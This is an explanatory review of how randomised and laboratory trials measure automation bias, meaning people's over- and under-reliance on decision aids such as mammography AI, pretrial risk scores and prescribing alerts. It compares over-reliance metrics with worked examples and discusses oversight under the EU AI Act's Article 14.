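# Limits of randomised trials for studying automated decision aids at work

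## Decision aids, automation bias and randomised trials

A decision aid is software that gives a person a recommendation, score, alert or mark but leaves the decision to that person. In breast screening, image-analysis software marks possible cancers on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. In some criminal courts, judges deciding on release before trial see a pretrial risk score, which uses facts such as the defendant's age and earlier arrests to estimate the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest. Prescribing software in hospitals checks each new order against the patient's allergies and other medicines and shows an alert when it finds a likely clash. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Software that decides alone is not a decision aid. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*,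 a review of how AI support affects doctors' diagnoses, describes one such system, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images afterwards.

Most research shows that decision aids improve clinicians' overall performance. *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), acknowledges this but adds that researchers often overlook the new errors the aids introduce.

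### Automation bias and its errors

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes an older wording, in which users accept computer output "as a heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Both wordings describe something in a person's thinking, which investigators cannot observe directly, though they can count behaviour.

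Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong. For example, a judge over-relies if she detains a defendant because of a high risk score based on someone else's arrest record, which was entered by mistake. Researchers measure over-reliance with several competing formulas, so a figure means little unless the reader knows which formula was used.

Under-reliance means rejecting the aid when it is right. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false alarms as a frequent cause of disuse. According to Sánchez, an outside evaluation of a sepsis alert used at hundreds of American hospitals found that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who responded by dismissing every alert would also dismiss the roughly 12% that were right.

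People who rely too much on an aid make two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the aid advised it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of these cases, and in 10% patients received drugs they did not need. In an omission error, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. Sánchez reports an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI marks. For cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the aid and 39% with it.

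For a mammography aid the possibilities are these:

| Aid's output | True state | Reader follows the aid | Reader goes against the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | Cancer | Correct recall | Missed cancer (under-reliance) |
| Mark | No cancer | Needless recall (commission error) | Correct |
| No mark | Cancer | Missed cancer (omission error) | Correct recall |
| No mark | No cancer | Correct | Needless recall (under-reliance) |

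Both definitions of error contain the word "because", but the table leaves it out. A reader who misses an unmarked cancer might have missed it without the aid too. In the British experiment, readers missed about 61% of these cancers with the aid and 29% without it, so only the difference of 32 percentage points is evidence of the aid's effect. The figure of a quarter for electrocardiograms has no unaided error rate subtracted, and some of those clinicians might have made the same wrong diagnosis from the trace alone. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines commission errors more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, so fewer of the same decisions count as errors.

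### What randomisation does

To learn how a mammography aid affects its radiologists, a hospital would need to compare what each radiologist finds using the aid with what the same radiologist would have found on the same occasion without it, but nobody can observe both. If the hospital instead compares radiologists who use the aid with those who do not, it mixes the effect of the aid with differences between the radiologists.

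In an invented example, senior radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers unaided, junior ones find 60, and the aid adds 5 for everybody. Seniors make up 80% of those who choose to use the aid and 20% of those who do not. Users then find 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 65 = 81 cancers in 100, and non-users find 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64. Of the gap of 17, 5 come from the aid and 12 from seniority, so comparing the two groups overstates the aid's effect more than threefold.

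A randomised trial assigns the aid by lottery, so both groups have roughly the same proportion of seniors, and of people who differ in ways that nobody recorded. If half of each group is senior, the aided group finds 75 cancers in 100 and the unaided group finds 70, so the aid adds 5.

In symbols, let Y(1) be the outcome with the aid and Y(0) the outcome without it, and let E stand for the average. The raw comparison of users with non-users splits into two parts:

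E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The first term on the right is the effect of the aid on its users, here 5. The term in brackets is the difference that would have existed without any aid, here 76 − 64 = 12. Assigning the aid by lottery makes this difference zero on average.

"On average" matters here because chance can still put more of the better readers on one side of a single small trial. Investigators express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points had a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The result is therefore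 compatible with a slight harm or a modest benefit.

A comparison of two randomised groups also cannot separate the aid's effect from the effects of anything else that differed between them by design. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading 5.0. But the new procedure also cut the reading workload by 44%, so we can attribute the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 only to the new procedure as a whole, not to the AI's marks on the images alone.

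### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is the degree to which researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the aid among the people and cases studied. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Randomisation improves internal validity but not external validity.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity but argues that its figures do not carry over directly to practice. The investigators had made up the suggestions, 12 of the 40 in the test set were wrong (far more than with systems in clinical use), and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. On this view, the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists but does not estimate how often it does so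 in routine screening. That seems right, although it leaves open whether the true figure is a little lower or lower by an order of magnitude.

The common trial designs differ in these two kinds of validity. A laboratory trial, which may be run online or in a simulator, is a randomised experiment on set cases with no real consequences. For example, in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe for nine scenarios in a simulated system whose alerts were correct, incorrect or absent. Because the investigators wrote the cases, they knew the right answers and could include as many planted errors (deliberately wrong outputs) as they needed.

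A workplace trial, such as MASAI, is a randomised experiment on real cases during ordinary work. This avoids artificial conditions, but some doubts about external validity remain because MASAI tested one AI system in one national programme. Its main outcomes also concern cancers detected and missed, so they do not show how often radiologists followed a wrong mark.

In a non-randomised field study, researchers observe real work without assigning participants to conditions. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection aid and the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This outcome matters to patients, but a change in the mix of patients or in the season could also explain part of the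 fall.

### From cockpits to language models

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in computer-aided pathology, credits the psychologist Kathleen Mosier with introducing the concept. In the 1990s, she and others studied how pilots handled automated warnings. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not, which is a reason not to rely on questionnaires in this field. According to *Black Box Warning*, Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for more information or to consider all the information they have. Medical researchers later studied the bias in image-reading software and prescribing alerts, and scholars of public administration did so as judges and benefit officers began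 to receive risk scores. The latest studies concern language models, which give advice in fluent text. Sánchez suspects that this fluency makes the bias more likely because it can convey more confidence than the content deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Human oversight and Article 14

The size of the effect matters because many rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. An aid with a 5% failure rate gives wrong advice in 500 of every 10,000 cases. If people catch 80% of those errors, 100 wrong decisions get through, compared with 400 if they catch only 20%. A regulator who does not know the catch rate cannot tell these situations apart, because the aid is the same in both.

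The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent rule of this kind. Its Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use, and it names automation bias. Under paragraph 4(b), in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as at 27 July 2026, overseers must be enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to keep in mind that people may tend to rely on the system's output automatically or too heavily. Under paragraph 4(d), they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. The article sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong output and does not require anyone to measure it.

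Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 without changing its wording. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For some regulated products, the Commission may also limit the requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law already protects people equally well.

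Legal scholars doubt that awareness of automation bias is the right remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places responsibility for awareness mainly on providers, the companies that supply a system, and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A hospital that gives its radiologists too little time per image may well lead them to rely too much on the system, whatever the provider's manual contains.

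How much working conditions affect automation bias is unsettled. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists workload, task complexity and time constraints as factors that make the bias more likely, whereas *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the evidence on time pressure ambiguous and the literature on causes in general inconclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, write that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort and when they held a more favourable attitude to AI. Investigators can randomly assign the effort required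 but not participants' existing attitudes, so the second finding is an association and weaker evidence of a cause.

Bengio and colleagues also report that researchers have limited access to data on how people interact with AI systems, including chatbots, in practice, which hinders independent evaluation of the effects on users. Long-term studies are also scarce. Outside researchers without this data have to set up a task and recruit people to do it, which is probably one reason so much of the evidence comes from short experiments.

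## How to choose a measure of over-reliance

The definition of over-reliance does not specify how to calculate it. Investigators have to decide which decisions count as following wrong advice and what total to divide them by. Depending on these choices, the same behaviour can give a rate of 5% or 55%.

### Five figures from one data set

In a hypothetical study, a radiologist reads 100 mammograms and decides whether to recall each woman, first alone and again after seeing the aid's advice. The advice is wrong in 20 cases. Alone, she is right in 14 of those 20 and wrong in 6. After seeing the advice, she switches to the wrong answer in 5 of the 14 and stays wrong in the other 6, so her wrong answers rise from 6 to 11.

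| Measure | Calculation | Result | Use it to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | 11/20 | 55% | how often a wrong output ends in a wrong decision |
| Switching | 5/14 | 36% | how easily wrong advice overturns a right judgement |
| Share of all decisions | 5/100 | 5% | how much of the whole workload wrong advice spoils |
| Excess over unaided error | 11/20 − 6/20 | 25 points | how many errors wrong advice adds |
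| Ratio to unaided error | 11/6 | 1.83 | how many times as likely an error becomes |

A regulator who wants to know how many of the aid's mistakes get past the radiologist needs the 55%, since a wrong decision harms the patient whether or not the radiologist would have made it without the aid. Someone testing a training course would look at switching. A hospital deciding whether to buy the aid needs the excess, to compare with the errors the aid prevents when it is right.

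The share of all decisions is the easiest figure to misread, because it is a product of three things:

share of all decisions = switching × unaided accuracy on wrong-advice cases × failure rate

Here the share is 5/14 × 14/20 × 20/100 = 5%. With a failure rate of 2% instead of 20%, the share would drop to 0.5%, although the radiologist would be just as easy to mislead.

The difficulty of the cases also matters. Suppose a second study has 40 wrong-advice cases among 200, and these are hard enough that the radiologist is right on her own in only 14 of the 40. She again switches to the wrong advice in 5 of those 14. Switching is still 36%, but agreement with wrong advice rises to 31/40, or 78%, while the excess halves to 12.5 points and the ratio falls to 1.19. Over-reliance is therefore worse in the second study when measured by agreement, but half as bad when measured by the excess.

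Ratios also leave out the baseline error rate. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%, a ratio of 1.26. That means about 8 extra errors per 100 cases with wrong advice if clinicians would err in 30 of them unaided, and about 16 if they would err in 60.

Switching misses any over-reliance in the 6 cases where the radiologist and the aid were both wrong from the start. The advice may have confirmed her in a mistake that she would have noticed on a second look, but her answer did not change. Switching also fits omission errors badly, because an aid that shows no mark gives no explicit advice to switch to. The excess can be used in both situations if the investigators have an unaided control. The difference of 32 percentage points in the British mammography experiment is an example. With a separate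 control group, the investigators also do not have to ask for an answer before giving the advice, and asking first can change how people use it.

### Denominators in published studies

The main result in *Stuck on Suggestions* is an automation bias rate of 7%. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The investigators counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The 7% is the share of aided assessments (38 of 560) in which an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side, where the AI estimate also lay.

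The 7% is the 38 times experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one, as a share of all 560 assessments. Because these include the assessments in which the AI was right, the figure does not mean that experts resisted wrong advice 93% of the time. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 assessments, and the experts had been right without it in 100 of those, the same 38 switches would give a rate of 38%. The paper notes that its 7% agrees with the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in earlier medical studies, but this means little unless the aids were wrong about equally often. The counts are more informative, since they show that experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse.

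Cutting the scale at 25% also discards the size of the errors. If the true value is 20% and an expert moves from 24% to 26% after seeing the AI estimate, this counts as automation bias. An expert who moves from 58% to 31% when the true value is 60% is not counted, because both answers are above 25%. This choice of measure affected a conclusion about time pressure. Experts made half their assessments under a ten-second countdown, and the rate of automation bias was 19 in 280 both with and without it. But in the cases counted as automation bias, the final estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. This difference is uncertain because there were only 19 cases in each group, but it suggests that the countdown made these errors larger.

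A comparison of military cadets with civilians uses a similar denominator. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger with some university education, from an earlier survey in nine countries. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of the easier trials with AI advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9%.

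These percentages are shares of 1,592 and 516 trials, including those with right advice. A regression on wrong-advice trials alone, adjusted for differences such as sex and practice scores, gives 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. The cadets' rate is still about half the civilian rate, but a reader who took 3.9% as the chance that a cadet accepts a wrong identification would underestimate it by about half.

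Kahn and colleagues also report that participants in both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount right advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. This conclusion is doubtful. The paper defines following as switching one's answer to match the advice, so a participant who was right from the start, received matching advice and kept her answer has not "followed" it. Kahn and colleagues describe keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests that they also kept those in which it matched. The 702 civilians had five easier trials each, 3,510 in all, and about 45% of trials included AI advice. That gives about 1,580 trials, close to the denominator of 1,592.

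If so, a simpler explanation for the counts is that civilians switched in 28% of disagreements, whoever was right. If half of the advice was right and civilians identified 65% of the aircraft correctly at first, they would follow wrong advice in 0.65 × 0.28 = 18% of wrong-advice trials and switch to right advice in 0.35 × 0.28 = 10% of right-advice trials. Both figures match the published counts. In this reconstruction, roughly 520 of the 718 "rejections" of right advice come from people who had already agreed with it.

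### Eight patterns and three views

There are eight possible patterns when a trial records whether a person's first answer, the advice and the person's final answer were each right. Researchers group these patterns differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI, meaning whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final answer. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which leaves out every case where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. Two took the dominance view, which sorts all eight patterns by whether they helped or harmed the decision.

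In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students, who chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum. Participants then saw the same images in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities that, unknown to them, one of the investigators had made up. For 3 of the 21 images, the highest probability was on a wrong diagnosis.

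| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 411 | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 44 | Appropriate | Left out |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 174 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 148 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 746 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
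| Wrong | Right | Right | 784 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 284 | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,848 | Appropriate | Left out |

On the traditional view, the over-reliance rate is (411 + 174)/777, or 75% of wrong-advice decisions. This is an upper limit on agreement with the advice, because there were three possible diagnoses and some participants may have settled on a wrong one that was not suggested. On the appropriateness view, the rate is 174/322, or 54%. Those 174 decisions are 3.2% of all 5,439. The error rate on the three images rose from 59% to 75%, an increase of 17 points and a ratio of 1.29.

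Hedman and colleagues published a different measure of automation bias from these. Following the dominance view, they divided the number of right answers that participants lost by the number they kept, 174/148, and reported 1.2. This ratio is 0 when there is no harm and 1 when participants lose half of their right answers, but the researchers interpret values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. Among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, accuracy on the three images fell from 56% to 36%. Their ratio was 0.9, however, and Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead them.

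Which group looks worse depends on the formula:

| Three images with wrong advice | Medical students | Doctors with 11 or more years |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before advice | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong after advice | 83% | 64% |
| Right answers lost for each one kept | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Excess over unaided error | 18 points | 20 points |
| Ratio to unaided error | 1.28 | 1.45 |

The students lost a larger fraction of their right answers, but the experienced doctors started with more right answers. A gap of 2 points on three images is too small to show that experience makes people more vulnerable, but it weakens the claim that experience protected the doctors.

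Some of the 174 lost answers may have nothing to do with the advice. People sometimes change their answers when they see a difficult image twice, and 44 of the 455 answers that began wrong became right even though the advice was wrong too. The excess allows for this by subtracting the 44 from the 174, but a comparison with a group that saw the images twice without advice would have been better. *Stuck on Suggestions* also lacks this comparison, since its experts never gave a second unaided estimate.

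Publishing all eight counts, as Hedman and colleagues did, lets readers calculate whichever measure they need and check the paper. For the 18 images with right advice, 78% of final answers were right according to the counts, but 83% according to the accuracy table. The two agree for the images with wrong advice, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the over-reliance figures above, but it makes any under-reliance figure from this study less certain.

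The name of a measure can mislead without the counts behind it. In the dominance view, the 784 decisions in which someone corrected a mistake by taking right advice are "beneficial over-reliance", which is a contradiction on the usual definition. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis defines over-reliance as switches from right to wrong divided by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. If the radiologist in the invented study first disagreed with right advice in 20 of the other 80 cases, this gives 5/(14 + 20), or 15%, a sixth figure for the same behaviour. The switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as a common measure of reliance, counts every change towards the advice, right or wrong. If she accepted the right advice in 12 of those 20 cases, her switch fraction is 17/34, or 50%,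 although 12 of the 17 switches corrected a mistake.

Little is known about how well any of these measures works with professionals. In 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and 7 experiments used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis warn that this limits how far the results apply to other tasks and people.

### Advice on a scale

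Some aids give a number, and people can move part of the way towards it. Researchers then often use the weight of advice, a measure from experiments on how people take advice from each other:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give this pathologist a 2.)

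The formula breaks down when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It also gives values below 0 for people who move away from the advice and above 1 for those who overshoot it. Many researchers cut such values back to 0 or 1, which can distort the average. *Stuck on Suggestions* instead uses a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

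This version doesn't show whether a person moved toward the advice or away from it. If a pathologist first estimates 20% and the advice is 40%, moving away from the advice to 10% gives a score of 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25, the same as moving toward it to 25%.

The experts in that study averaged 0.51. According to the paper, people usually move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI averaged 0.54. Neither comparison shows whether 0.51 is too much. If the errors of both estimates are independent and average out to zero, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

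V(first) / (V(first) + V(advice))

where V is the variance, the average squared error. If expert and AI are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's variance is a third of the expert's, the best weight is 0.75, and an expert at 0.51 relies on it too little. The weight of advice is therefore a measure of influence. To say anything about over-reliance, investigators have to calculate it separately for good and bad advice. The pathology experts moved towards the AI estimate in both cases, though less when it was poor.

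### Trust questionnaires

Asking people how much they trust an aid is much easier than planting errors and counting responses, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review included self-reports of some kind. But trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour like reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to. For example, a benefits officer with a long queue may follow a risk score she considers poor.

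Questionnaires can help to explain why people follow an aid, but they cannot replace a count of how often people follow it when it is wrong. In the West Point comparison, the cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a seven-statement trust scale (0.61 against 0.59, out of 1) but followed wrong advice half as often. In the regression, the trust score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. In the eardrum study, participants' average confidence on the three images with wrong advice stayed at 3.2 out of 6 after they saw the advice, while their accuracy fell from 41% to 25%.

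### Rational reliance

All the measures so far judge a decision by its outcome, but a sensible policy can turn out badly in a particular case. In the invented study, the radiologist and the aid disagree in 34 cases; the aid is right in 20 and she is right in 14. If she cannot tell which cases are which, her best policy is to always follow the aid. She then gets 80 of the 100 cases right, instead of the 74 she manages alone. But she also follows the aid in all 20 cases it gets wrong, so her switching rate is 100%.

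Omission errors raise the same problem. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a fault does not by itself prove that the operator monitoring an automated system is complacent, because even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will miss some. Suppose that one unflagged case in 1,000 contains a fault, that a check takes one minute, and that a missed fault does as much harm as losing 200 minutes of work. A check then takes one minute but saves only 0.2 minutes on average, so the best policy is not to check, and the operator misses every unflagged fault. If a missed fault does as much harm as losing 5,000 minutes, a check saves five minutes on average, and not checking is negligent.

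On this argument, an investigator cannot call reliance excessive without first working out how much reliance would have been right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a method. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own:

reliance level = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ own first answer)

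A stricter measure of over-reliance compares a person's level of reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the same case, first answer and recommendation, knows how often each source is right in cases of that kind, and picks the better one. A person over-relies by this measure only if her level of reliance is higher than the ideal one.

Suppose the radiologist's 34 disagreements with the aid split evenly by image quality. The aid is right on 15 of the 17 sharp images, and the radiologist is right on 12 of the 17 blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid on the sharp images and the radiologist on the blurred ones. Adding the 60 cases in which both were right from the start gives 60 + 15 + 12 = 87 right answers at a reliance level of 50%.

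The radiologist's reliance level is also 50%, because she followed the aid in 5 cases where it was wrong and 12 where it was right. She ends with 81 right answers, 6 short of the possible 87. This shortfall comes entirely from following the aid on the wrong images, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. A colleague with the same first answers who always follows the aid ends with 80. His shortfall of 7 is reliance loss, because he follows the aid too often and no one with a reliance level of 100% could do better. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that collaboration could add, which here is 87 − 80 = 7, because the better party alone scores 80. Her discrimination loss is therefore 6/7, or 86%, and his reliance loss is 7/7, or 100%.

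The two radiologists need different remedies. One already follows the aid as often as she should, so telling her to be more sceptical would not help. She needs to learn that it does better on sharp images. The other needs to stop following it on blurred ones. The usual count records 5 errors of over-reliance for her and 14 for him, but it does not show that their problems differ. Guo and colleagues also argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet in several experiments most of the loss came from people who accepted wrong recommendations.

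Measuring the loss in outcomes also shows when departing from the ideal level of reliance does no harm. If a person and an aid are equally unreliable on every kind of case, it makes no difference whose answer she chooses, so even a reliance level far from the ideal causes no loss.

The main objection is that the ideal depends on how often the person and the aid are right in each kind of case and on the value given to each outcome, which investigators seldom know outside a laboratory. A hospital, for example, would have to identify cases of wrong advice in live work to learn how often an aid fails, which is difficult, and there is no agreement on how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer.

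Even in a laboratory, it is debatable whether to judge over-reliance by the true probability that the advice is right or by what the participant had reason to believe. In the West Point experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random, so an ideal decision-maker who knew the design would have ignored the advice. But the investigators told some participants that the system had undergone extensive testing and training. A participant who believed this and deferred to the system over-relied by the first standard, but hardly by the second. Investigators can narrow the gap between the two standards by telling participants how accurate the aid is on the cases in the study.

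The objection limits the method but doesn't rule it out, because investigators sometimes need only a rough range for how much worse one error is than the other. About 12% of the sepsis alerts described earlier were correct, so responding to an alert is worthwhile if missing sepsis is more than about 7.3 times as bad as a needless check (0.88/0.12). A doctor who responds to every alert is wrong 88% of the time, but anyone who thinks a miss is 20 or 50 times as bad should not call this over-reliance. If the plausible range includes 7.3, investigators can report the eight counts and the excess error, but they have no grounds for calling the behaviour irrational.

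## How a laboratory trial of automation bias is run

To calculate how many errors wrong advice adds, investigators need cases with known answers, enough instances of wrong advice to measure its effect, and comparable people who decide without the advice. Ordinary work rarely provides all three at once, so investigators create these conditions in a laboratory trial, and how they do so affects what the final figure means.

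### Choosing the cases and the errors

Investigators begin by collecting cases whose right answers they know. For *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an expert panel that included four hospital doctors and two pharmacists advised on the nine scenarios. Each scenario had a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient while the others were clearly safe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Such checks matter because if the answer key is wrong, advice planted as an error is actually good, and the investigators count people who followed it as biased.

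Professionals have little time for experiments, so trials use few cases. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, used only eight so that enough physicians would finish. A panel of radiologists from several institutions chose the cases to cover different diseases and levels of difficulty. With so few cases, one unusually hard image can shift the overall result.

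Wrong advice can also add few errors on hard cases, because people already get many of them wrong without it, as in the second invented study of the radiologist. It can add more errors on easier cases, but there it is easier to spot.

The investigators then choose which outputs will be wrong, because a good aid makes too few mistakes of its own to study. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI system, and the system's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided observations, or 2.3%. At that rate, investigators need almost 4,400 decisions to get 100 that were made on wrong advice. If they make 30% of the outputs wrong, they need 334.

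An aid also tends to make mistakes on hard cases, where people would often err without it. Investigators can avoid this problem by planting errors and varying which cases have them. For example, half of the readers could see wrong advice on image A and right advice on image B, while the other half see the reverse. Both images then count equally in the comparison between wrong and right advice.

Participants must be able to detect a planted error. The protocol of *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a trial with doctors in Pakistan, called for "subtle yet clinically significant errors" that trained doctors should be able to identify. If nobody could have spotted the error from the information provided, following the advice was reasonable, and the trial measures the difficulty of the case instead of a bias. An absurd error may make participants stop trusting the aid altogether.

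### Making the aid credible

People will not rely on an aid they think is fake. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which radiologists saw invented suggestions presented as an AI's. They first read ten mammograms on which every suggestion was right. After the test set, the least experienced readers rated the supposed AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10, although it had been wrong on 12 of the 50 images.

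Investigators can also use instructions to make an aid credible. Lyell and colleagues showed their students a video of alerts working correctly and told them that testing had found the alerts highly accurate but occasionally wrong. They also told them always to check alerts against an on-screen drug reference. In the experiment, alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. This method therefore relies on a false statement, which investigators have to disclose to participants at the end.

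Researchers can learn from asking participants how accurate they thought the aid was. In a flight-monitoring experiment, students estimated that an automated monitor announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Although they underestimated the monitor, many of them missed events that it did not announce.

### Assigning conditions and recording decisions

Investigators can randomise either people or cases. If they randomise people, one group works with the aid and another without it, so nobody's experience in one condition affects their work in the other. However, the groups differ by chance in skill, so the investigators need more participants. If they randomise cases, each participant works in all conditions and serves as their own comparison, which cancels out differences in skill. But someone who has caught a wrong alert may check later alerts more closely.

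People also cannot see the same case for the first time twice, so the second design needs different cases for each condition. Lyell and colleagues therefore randomly assigned the nine scenarios to the nine conditions for each student. They also randomised the order, including whether the scenarios without alerts came first or last. They calculated that 120 students would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points.

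Investigators who plan such a study must not treat all decisions as independent. If 44 doctors each diagnose six cases, there are 264 decisions, but a strong doctor tends to do well on all six. The usual correction divides the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With six decisions and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2, so the 264 decisions carry as much information as 132 independent ones. Adding cases per doctor helps less than adding doctors.

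The investigators also have to decide in advance what counts as an error. The flight experiment counted an omission only when a student did not respond to an event at all, because even a wrong response showed that the student had noticed it. If participants give open-ended answers, such as a diagnosis with reasons, someone has to grade the text, preferably without knowing which advice each participant saw.

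Some investigators record what people look at as well as what they decide. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye-tracking in the British mammography experiment showed readers looking at cancers less often and for less time when the software had failed to mark them. Automation bias is defined by a reduced search for evidence, which eye-tracking measures more directly than a count of errors does.

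### Flight monitoring with and without an aid

The classic comparison with an unaided group is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which measured error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report on research funded by NASA, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

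Each student completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 real or supposed events of this kind. For students with the aid, the screen displayed instructions for responding to events, but the aid gave no instruction for six real events and a wrong one on six other occasions. The investigators told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

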